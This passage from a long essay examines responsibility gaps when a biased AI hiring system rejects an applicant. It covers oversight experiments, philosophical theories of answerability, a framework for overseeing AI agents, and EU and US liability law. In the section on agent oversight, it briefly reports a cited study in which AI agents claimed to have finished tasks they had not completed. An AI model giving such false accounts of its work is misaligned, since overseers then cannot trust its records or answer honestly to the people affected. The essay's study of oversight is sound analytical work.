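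Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment on the rental housing market in which explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, and the effect continued after the researchers removed both the predictions and the explanations. If that also happens in hiring, Herbert could go on marking down applicants from April's college after his company replaced the system.

### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

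Expertise did not help much in a test on clinicians. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model and some with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also received explanations of the predictions.

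| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model most. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the highlighted bones gave clinicians good reason to suspect bias and ignore the prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

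The explanations recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could be fairly useful or slightly harmful. They are unlikely to undo most of the loss.

A heatmap is a poor explanation by Baum and colleagues' standards, because it shows which parts of the image affected the model's output but not what those parts represent. A clinician has to work out that highlighted bones stand for old age, just as Herbert has to work out that a postcode stands for race. A sentence such as "the model raised the risk because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, but this experiment didn't test one.

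Later research on medical images is mixed. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. This favours an approach that Baum and colleagues think is less informative, though people can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them find errors.

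*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of how people without medical training understand radiology reports, found that explanations could lead people to the right answer even when both they and the AI had been wrong. The explanation of a bad prediction apparently made them reconsider their own judgment. Baum and colleagues focus on cases where Herbert disagrees with the system, but this finding suggests that an explanation might also help him when they agree. If he and the system would both reject April, reading the system's bad reasons could make him notice that his own are just as bad.

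However, positive results often come from easier conditions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people trust a system more will look helpful in such a test, but April needs one that makes Herbert trust the system less when it is wrong.

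### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

People who receive a biased recommendation tend to adopt the bias, and an explanation would have to counteract that tendency. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this in hiring, using AI recommendations without explanations. Their 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to construction manager. In each round, they read five résumés and chose three people to interview. Four applicants were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified applicant or an error made the AI recommend applicants in the wrong proportions, which left 1,526 rounds.

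The researchers matched the four qualified résumés for quality and used names and club memberships to indicate race. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose more from one group than the other. The table shows how often White applicants were the majority of those chosen for well-paid jobs.

| Simulated AI's recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Participants who chose mostly White applicants |
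|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When a moderately biased AI advised them, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models.

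The applicants were about equally good, so a participant lost nothing in any one round by using the AI to break a tie. Baum and colleagues' argument depends on such cases, in which a person's own reasons don't settle the matter and a recommendation can decide it. The experiment suggests that people then follow the recommendation nearly every time.

Participants also had little chance of noticing the bias. Each of them saw only one round of severely biased recommendations. If an unbiased system picked two of the four qualified applicants at random, it would pick both White applicants one time in six, so one such round proves nothing. Five in a row would be a different matter, since the chance of that is

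(1/6)^5 = 1/7,776

or about 0.01%. A person who screens applicants all year could spot the pattern by keeping count. But an explanation of a single ranking doesn't show a pattern, unless it happens to mention race or a proxy that the reader recognises. For this kind of bias, Herbert might learn more from a monthly table of whom the system recommends than from a page of reasons about April.

In some conditions, even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor shifted their choices substantially towards them, as did participants who said the recommendations hadn't been important to their decisions. This matters for New York City's law, which exempts an employer from auditing a tool if its managers treat the output as one consideration among several. Herbert could sincerely tell his company that he gives the ranking little weight when it influences him more than he realizes.

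Experience of hiring also made no clear difference. Taking an implicit association test beforehand may have helped. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

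The people in the experiment had no real vacancy to fill, and because all the applicants had men's names, it did not test how people respond to bias against Black women. They also had only four minutes for five résumés, but real recruiters are often in a hurry too. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, so most employers seem to be relying on someone like Herbert to catch mistakes.

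### Whether overseers feel responsible

One argument for keeping a human in the loop is that a person who feels responsible will take care. *Don't blame me* describes an experiment on how responsible people feel. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

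People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. But people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six, so even a small choice seems to be enough to make people feel more responsible.

The group with one action also made the best decisions in the first nine videos, because the AI had left them only the right action. They could have refused that action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Narrowing the choice to four or two actions did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the AI made the drone safer only when it also reduced people's sense of responsibility.

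It is less clear whether they blamed the AI instead. The abstract reports that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Both report no significant difference in judgments of the developer's responsibility.

The experiment did not test explanations, and it measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. A careless manager, for example, may feel no guilt. Because having two options was enough to make people feel responsible, a company could make Herbert feel responsible for April's rejection by adding a second button to his screen, even if pressing it would change nothing. *Don't blame me* warns designers against such pseudo-choices and argues that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

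### When the overseer takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the organisation that built or deployed it. Lima and colleagues make a similar point about users of algorithms, who may take on responsibility that belongs to developers because users are closer to the harm.

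An explanation could make this worse for Herbert. Without one, he can say he had no way of knowing why the system ranked April last. If he gets one, the company has a record that her postcode and college were on his screen when he clicked "approve". The company can then tell April that he had all the information he needed, even if he had only two minutes to read it and nobody had taught him what a proxy is.

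*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, because they depend on many technical decisions about how the person and machine work together. It recommends that the law consider how effective a particular arrangement is before assigning responsibility, and avoid scapegoating the people in it.

Herbert can still be at fault even if most people would have made the same mistake. The tugboat operators were held liable for not having radios, although most other operators didn't have them either. April can fairly blame Herbert for ignoring what the explanation showed if he had time to read it, knew about proxies and had the authority to overrule the ranking. But a company can't treat his approval as proof that the decision was fair if it can predict from published experiments that someone in his position will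 probably follow a biased system.

Before relying on the reviewer, the company could test him by adding 40 invented applications to his queue, each ranked unfairly low because of a postcode or a college, and counting how many rankings he corrects. If he misses 30, his managers know that he doesn't protect applicants from the system's bias. If they change nothing and the company rejects April's application the following month, they bear much of the blame.

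## Can someone owe an answer for a harm without being at fault?

Several philosophers think April can demand an answer from the people behind the hiring system even if they all did everything right. Some conclude that there is no responsibility gap. Others accept that there is a gap and want people to take responsibility anyway.

### An abundance of answerable people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener builds his case on an accident that the philosopher Bernard Williams described. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be callous of him to treat the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to demand an answer. The driver owes them an account of what he did and how he took care, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and failed. He owes it even if they already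 know he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him.

On this view, two conditions are enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

1. They caused it or contributed to it.
2. They had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because neither condition requires fault. Strict liability in law doesn't require fault either, but it can make people pay for a harm, while strict answerability only obliges them to answer for it.

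Kiener argues that a reason to do something remains after a person fails to do it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The lorry driver had good reason to protect pedestrians. He took every precaution and a child died anyway, so the next best thing he can do is answer to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, and admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

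Kiener gives a hiring algorithm that discriminates as one example of a harm that people must guard against. The engineer who added postcodes, the testers who passed the system and the managers who bought it each owe April an answer if they contributed to her rejection.

Kiener argues that when several people contribute to a harm, one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds it up when fog briefly clears. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for all of it. A larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer, but a person either is answerable or isn't. He excludes people whose mistakes had no effect, such as the designer of a faulty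 backup system that was never used.

This is a good reply to the worry that responsibility can be spread among so many people that nobody has more than a small share. Kiener accepts that it creates a practical problem, since April can't question forty people and picking one would be arbitrary.

Kiener's denial of the gap also depends on what he means by responsibility. The many people he considers responsible are like the lorry driver, whom nobody should blame. Even if he is right about them, April could still have no one to blame.

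Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, believe that responsibility gaps exist, but describe two other ways of denying them. One is to say that nobody did wrong because the system met an accepted standard. A hospital might tolerate a system that gets 2.5% of its diagnoses wrong, just as a buyer may tolerate a batch of goods in which 2.5% are defective. The other is to hold whoever delegated the decision responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that clinicians who let software allocate scarce resources by lottery are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board.

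Neither works well for April. An acceptable error rate may justify using the system, but rejecting her because of her race is still unfair. Herbert's company didn't choose the bias or know about it, unlike the clinicians with the lottery, who know the odds and have chosen them.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether gaps exist. They think the debate has stalled because its participants disagree, often without noticing, about what responsibility is. On one view, a person is responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew, and other people's resentment is at best a guide to those facts. On the opposite view, which goes back to Strawson, our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible.

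Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found that all those who believe in responsibility gaps see responsibility as having fixed conditions rather than depending on a practice. Seven is a small sample, and they sorted the authors partly by vocabulary, such as how much each one writes about control. But the pattern makes sense, because a new machine can leave fixed conditions unmet, while people can adapt a practice to the machine.

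But the practice can't make anyone at all responsible. Toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them. Defenders of the second view therefore usually add that a response such as resentment must be fitting. It is hard to see how a change of custom could make it fitting to resent a developer who took every reasonable care. It is easier to imagine a custom that lets April demand an explanation from that developer, because asking for one doesn't accuse anybody.

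### Two poisoned rivers

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses mathematics to study decisions for which no individual is responsible. Under its strict test, a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did.

Suppose two factories, A and B, each have 20 kg of a pollutant beside a river, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The table shows who is responsible under this test if the fish die.

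| Who dumps the pollutant | Both decide at once | A decides first and B sees the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Nobody | Nobody |
| Only B | Nobody | B |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody |

When the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump. When A goes first and holds back, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it dumps. When A goes first and dumps, neither factory could have guaranteed that the fish would live.

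But A could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible if the fish died, by holding back and leaving the matter entirely to B. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that if several parties each decide once, in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level.

In the first row of the table, Factory A poisons the river alone and B does nothing, yet under this test A is not responsible because B might have poisoned the river too. That makes the test a poor one for blame, since no one would accept that excuse from a polluter. Kiener's two conditions do identify A as responsible, so the gap in this example comes from an overly demanding definition.

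Second-order responsibility is still a useful idea. If a paper submitted to a conference goes unreviewed because no one was assigned to review it, the person who should have assigned a reviewer is responsible. Similarly, if no one at Herbert's company had the job of checking rejected applications, April can ask who should have assigned it.

Votes are a harder case because, as in Pettit's example of the pay cut, it may be that no member of the committee could block the result alone. Jiang and Naumov report a theorem by Braham and van Hees about such decisions that uses a milder test, which is whether a person failed to take the action most likely to prevent the outcome. According to the theorem, a procedure that never leaves responsibility missing or fragmented must let one person dictate the result. A company could avoid such gaps by letting Herbert alone decide whom to hire, but it might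 make worse decisions.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, aim for a more general result. They study groups in which people and AI agents react to one another, such as traders and the trading software they supervise. Every member of the group, human or artificial, receives a share of responsibility for each kind of outcome. The shares must meet four conditions:

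1. Nobody has a share in an outcome unless they had a causal effect on it.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

To measure an AI agent's autonomy, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two fractions. One is how much of its behaviour falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in a feedback loop with n members. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. The shares can then add up to at most

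n × (1 − Λ)

which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. In a loop of three with Λ = 0.7, the limit is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and explanations can't change this unless they make the agents less autonomous.

If all this were right, it would settle the matter for some systems but not for April's. The result requires a loop in which software adapts to people's reactions while the decision is still being made. A system that ranks April and then stops has no such loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that people can always allocate responsibility fully in such cases. Yet April's case is a standard example of a responsibility gap. Full allocation may not help her either, because some of the responsibility can go to the software.

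The second condition is also much too strict. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. Under this condition he bears at most 1% of the responsibility for the death, and the other 99% has to go to people who could foresee it no better than he could. The conditions therefore conflict even in an ordinary road accident without AI. In their proof that a fair allocation exists below the threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid the problem by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

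The limit on foresight is also doubtful. It is inferred from how little each member knows about the agents' beliefs. But if a trading system loses money on 95% of days, its supervisor can confidently predict a loss without knowing anything about the system's beliefs.

The fourth condition assumes that responsibility is a fixed total divided among people, which Kiener rejects. If Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for the crash, their shares add up to 2, not 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, but this only checks that the calculations agree with the model. The theorem is a reason to stop dividing responsibility into shares capped by foresight, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

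### Volunteering to answer

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed closing any responsibility gap by having a military commander accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. But people can't make themselves blameworthy by announcing it. A commander who was at fault is to blame even without the announcement, and if she wasn't at fault, the announcement doesn't make blaming her any more fitting.

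However, people may be able to make themselves answerable. Kiener has argued that someone can do this simply by declaring it, much as a person takes on an obligation by making a promise. The person who receives a promise can insist on it or release the promiser from it. If Herbert declared himself answerable to April, she could likewise insist on an explanation or decline one. The declaration would have to come from someone who helped to develop or use the system, because an apology from a stranger would mean little to her. Since people may not volunteer, a company could make answerability a condition of certain jobs.

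Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and that the declaration gives April permission to turn to this person in particular. That also eases the problem of abundance, because it isn't arbitrary to question someone who has offered to answer. The offer has to be genuine, because otherwise the volunteer is just a scapegoat.

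Trystan Goetze's idea of moral entanglement also involves people taking responsibility for something they didn't do. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe it as a form of vicarious responsibility. Parents take this kind of responsibility when they apologise to a neighbour whose window their child broke. A developer could do the same for its hiring system. The comparison suits a firm that maintains and profits from the system for years better than it suits an engineer who worked on it for a week.

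Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is confident that it is benign, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should voluntarily share responsibility for such a death, even though they are not strictly to blame for it. Sharing responsibility keeps the whole burden from falling on the radiologist.

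They borrow the idea of "forced supererogation", in which a person must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong for which no one can blame them. So if the hospital refused to take any responsibility, it would act wrongly, but the patient's family couldn't blame it. This would leave the family in the uncomfortable position of depending on the hospital's goodwill.

Lang and colleagues make this proposal for healthcare and leave open whether it suits other fields. The proposal would probably be weaker in hiring. A doctor has a relationship with the patient and a professional duty of care, but Herbert may never have met April. His company also has a reason to keep quiet, since she could sue.

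### Rules for an agent, set in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that doesn't depend on volunteers. The 2022 paper on April's case, also led by Baum, proposed that a person should make each decision with the help of an explanation. That is impractical for AI agents, which pursue a goal through a long series of small actions. A person who approves every action gains little from having an agent, but reviewing only the overall results reveals a harm too late.

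In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, which runs to dozens of messages an hour. It declines some meetings, each time for a sensible reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. She takes supervision seriously and would object to this pattern, though she would see nothing wrong with any single refusal.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that the person in charge, whom they call the principal, should work in a repeating cycle:

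1. Before the agent starts, the principal writes a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh and the circumstances in which it must hand a decision back.
2. The agent works within the agenda, and the system keeps a record of what it did and why.
3. The principal inspects the record for patterns as well as individual mistakes, and hears from people the agent has affected.
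4. The principal revises the agenda, and the cycle starts again.

The agenda has to contain reasons as well as rules, because a good reason in one case can be outweighed in another. For example, the research leader's agent may normally turn down journalists it doesn't know, but not one who is an old collaborator of hers.

Suppose Herbert uses such an agent to advertise a post, shortlist applicants and arrange interviews. He tells it to look for management experience, to ignore postcodes and to refer to him any experienced applicant it ranks near the bottom. After a month, he notices that it offers interviews at a day's notice and that applicants with young children keep dropping out, a problem no single invitation would have revealed. He adds a week's notice to the agenda.

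Suppose that Herbert does all this well, and the agent still rejects April because of her race, through a combination of details that nobody had thought of. Baum, Kiener and colleagues would hold him answerable to her. They argue that a role brings obligations to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions. Someone who delegates work to an agent guards against those harms by writing, inspecting and revising the agenda. They adopt the legal philosopher Antony Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. A human resources manager has to guard against discrimination, so if the agent discriminates, Herbert must answer for it, whether or not he could have foreseen what it did to April.

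He can answer by showing that the agent's decision was justified, offering an excuse for a shortfall in the agenda, denying that the agent caused the harm, or arguing that preventing it was not part of his role. If none of these answers is true, he can still acknowledge what happened and apologise. April may blame him only if he can neither justify nor excuse what happened. She keeps her right to ask even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her application.

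Herbert can be blamed in the usual way if he wrote the agenda carelessly or never read the record. If he wrote it carefully and read the record properly, but the agent ignored the agenda because of how its developer built it, the developer has to answer for the harm. April may be entitled to a full answer from each of them.

### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that people are answerable for harms like this. In his view, a person is answerable only for what reflects their judgment. One sign that something reflects a person's judgment is that it would make sense for them to look back and change how they make decisions. The lorry driver has nothing to change, and neither does Herbert if his agenda was as good as anyone could have made it. Shoemaker also argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against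 what they were doing. Herbert had no such opportunity, because nothing alerted him to what was happening to April's application.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues adopt a reply from Kiener's earlier work. They agree that Herbert is answerable only if he had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against discriminating, but they think an earlier opportunity is enough. He couldn't have stopped April's rejection, but he had months in which to take precautions against discrimination, and each precaution was a response to those reasons.

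The reply is only partly convincing. Shoemaker could say that Herbert used his earlier opportunity as well as anyone could, so he has nothing left to answer for. Only the harm is left, and whether a careful person causes harm is partly luck. If two equally careful managers have identical agendas, but only one manager's agent comes across an applicant like April, only that manager has a victim to answer to. Baum, Kiener and colleagues say that people are answerable for what their agents do within their role however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether the answer ends in a justification, an excuse or blame. But the other manager has no wrong to explain, so luck still decides which of them faces a demand like April's.

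Luck would be a terrible basis for blaming someone, but it is a more reasonable basis for expecting an explanation from them, since explaining is a fairly small burden for a careful person and the people involved are best placed to do it. Part of the disagreement may also be over the word "responsible". Shoemaker could agree that the lorry driver ought to speak to the child's parents and still deny that this makes him responsible for the death. For April, the word matters less than whether she can insist on an answer.

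### An answer in place of a culprit

On this account, the company owes April reasons, but not someone to blame. It would have to tell her what the system was supposed to consider, how it was tested, what went wrong with her application and what the company will do about it. The 2022 paper argued that a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone and call for sanctions. Kiener asks why anyone would still need that once people reliably answer for the harms they cause. Blame may follow if the answers reveal a fault, but otherwise he sees no use for it.

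If everyone took proper care, a sincere answer may be the most that April can fairly ask of them. But her case is still a responsibility gap as defined at the start, because there is no one she can fittingly blame. Strict answerability leaves that gap open, though it meets her demand for an answer, which even careful people can give.

That demand may be more useful to April in practice, because when she is rejected she has no idea whether anyone was at fault. If the company must answer, it has to produce the test results, the agenda and the record of what the agent did, and these may expose the engineer who noticed the skewed rankings and kept quiet. If the company only has to answer when someone proves fault, it can say that nobody could have known.

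A right to an answer is of little use to people who don't know there is anything to ask about. April, for example, may have received only a polite rejection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that people need recognised standing and resources to challenge a decision, as well as a readable record of it. Herbert's company would at least have to tell applicants that an agent had assessed them, and whom to ask about it.

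Answers can also become a formality. A company could write one regretful paragraph and send it to everyone who complains. Baum, Kiener and colleagues worry about "oversight theatre", in which people write agendas and file inspection records that change nothing. They say their framework makes this pretence easier to spot but can't prevent it. They also think people should put off using high-risk agents that they can't oversee properly, and that experience with deployed agents suggests proper oversight is currently lacking. In one study they cite, agents reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. If the record Herbert relies on is false, he can't give April an honest answer.

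The framework covers one person in charge of one or more agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues don't extend it to several people who share oversight, to agents that negotiate with one another or to cases where an institution is in charge. This is a serious limit for April, whose complaint is mainly against a company. Herbert may have written the agenda, but other people chose the software and decided how much time he had to inspect its work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues also don't settle who should compensate April, who would still be without the job and the salary even if everyone involved gave her a full and honest answer.

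## Who is liable in law when no one is to blame?

The law sometimes makes a company pay for a harm that is nobody's fault. April's best chance of compensation is under anti-discrimination law, because the general rules on accidents and defective products deal mainly with injuries and damaged property. But even that law may not help her if the system's bias is very rare.

### Carelessness, defects and employees

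Negligence is liability for carelessness. The law firm Freshfields, summarising a 2026 statement on how English law applies to AI, lists the main elements of negligence as duty, breach, causation and foreseeability. To win, April would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and thereby caused her rejection, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is fairly easy to show, since everyone in the field knows that hiring systems can be biased. But if the developer audited the system carefully, it can use the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. April's claim then fails for much the same reason that nobody is to blame. Her claim might fail earlier, on duty, because English and American courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses, such as a lost salary.

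Many countries apply strict liability to defective products, which means the victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but in principle it doesn't matter whether the maker could have foreseen the harm. Passing an audit doesn't matter much either, because the maker can still be liable for a defect that the auditors missed.

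Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If Herbert learns that the ranking depends on race and follows it anyway, his company has to pay, whether or not it could have foreseen what he would do. But somebody has to commit a wrong first, and if Herbert reasonably trusted the system's certificate, he may not have committed one. The software can't be the wrongdoer instead because, as the law firm Ashurst points out, AI has no legal personality.

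### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, is a strict liability law. It treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that go on the market after that date.

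At least as far as compensation is concerned, the directive rejects Matthias's view that it is unjust to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a machine learns after delivery. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Suppose that his toy robot learns its way around a home and injures a child. The family's claim would work like this:

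1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, which could include an audit report. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
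3. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that it is likely. They don't have to explain how the robot's software works.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This brings back something like foreseeability, but in a much stricter form, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what this manufacturer knew. A clean audit therefore isn't enough if a better test available at the time would have found the defect. Countries can abolish this defence for particular types of product. Where it remains, the family may get nothing for an undiscoverable defect, which is also the case where it is most likely that no one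 is to blame.

April can't use most of this. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss should not trigger liability by itself. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she could try to claim if the rejection made her clinically depressed. She would have to persuade a court that a biased ranking makes software unsafe. Any compensation would be for the illness and its consequences, not for the lost job.

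The directive leaves other laws in place, including the EU's anti-discrimination laws, which suit April's case much better. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer who discriminates based on sex is liable even without fault. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, but those facts are hard for someone like April to get.

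In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier. It would have covered discrimination by AI in recruitment, for example, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and published the formal notice that October in *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The withdrawn proposal would mostly have helped victims prove claims based on fault, so it would have been of little use to April if everyone had taken proper care.

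### "The AI did it" is no defence in California

Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, when sued, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

AB 316 therefore removes a bad excuse without creating any new liability. A developer can't defend itself in a Californian court just by saying that its system taught itself to discriminate. It can still argue that it tested the system carefully and could not have foreseen this particular bias. If that is true, April would probably lose a negligence claim with or without AB 316. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI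 Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether the firm that supplies a screening tool can be liable for discrimination along with the employers that use it. Derek Mobley, who sued the software company Workday in 2023, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and went to Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

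Workday argued that federal anti-discrimination laws didn't cover it, because it only sells software. Those laws bind employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating to it the job of rejecting applicants. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) gives an example close to April's case. A vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, but the employers who use it don't. The employers did not discriminate intentionally, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that the agency theory is intended to address this gap.

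She describes a gap in liability, not in responsibility, because the vendor in her example knows exactly what it is doing and is plainly to blame. The danger there is that the law would not hold a guilty party liable, whereas in the April case there may be no guilty party.

Mobley's federal claims now rest on disparate impact. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, regardless of intent, unless it shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. This comes close to strict liability. An audit matters here because its impact ratios are evidence of whether the practice excludes a group, and a company with a bad ratio can still lose even if it was careful.

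But a disparate impact claim needs a pattern, and the bias that survives a good audit may not produce one. Suppose 10,000 Black women apply through a system that should shortlist 1,700 of them, and a rare flaw wrongly rejects ten of those 1,700. The selection rate falls from 17% to 16.9%. No court would see a disparate impact in so small a drop. April could instead claim intentional discrimination, but nobody intended to discriminate. So American anti-discrimination law may also leave her without a claim in the cases where a responsibility gap is most likely.

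Even when there is a pattern, applicants may struggle to prove it. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants also wanted data about the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday did not control that data, although some of the customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that they stay confidential. This is sensible for a company that expects lawsuits but bad for applicants, because the company can then advertise that it tests for bias without showing anyone what it found. However, the company can't normally rely on confidential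 test results in its own defence.

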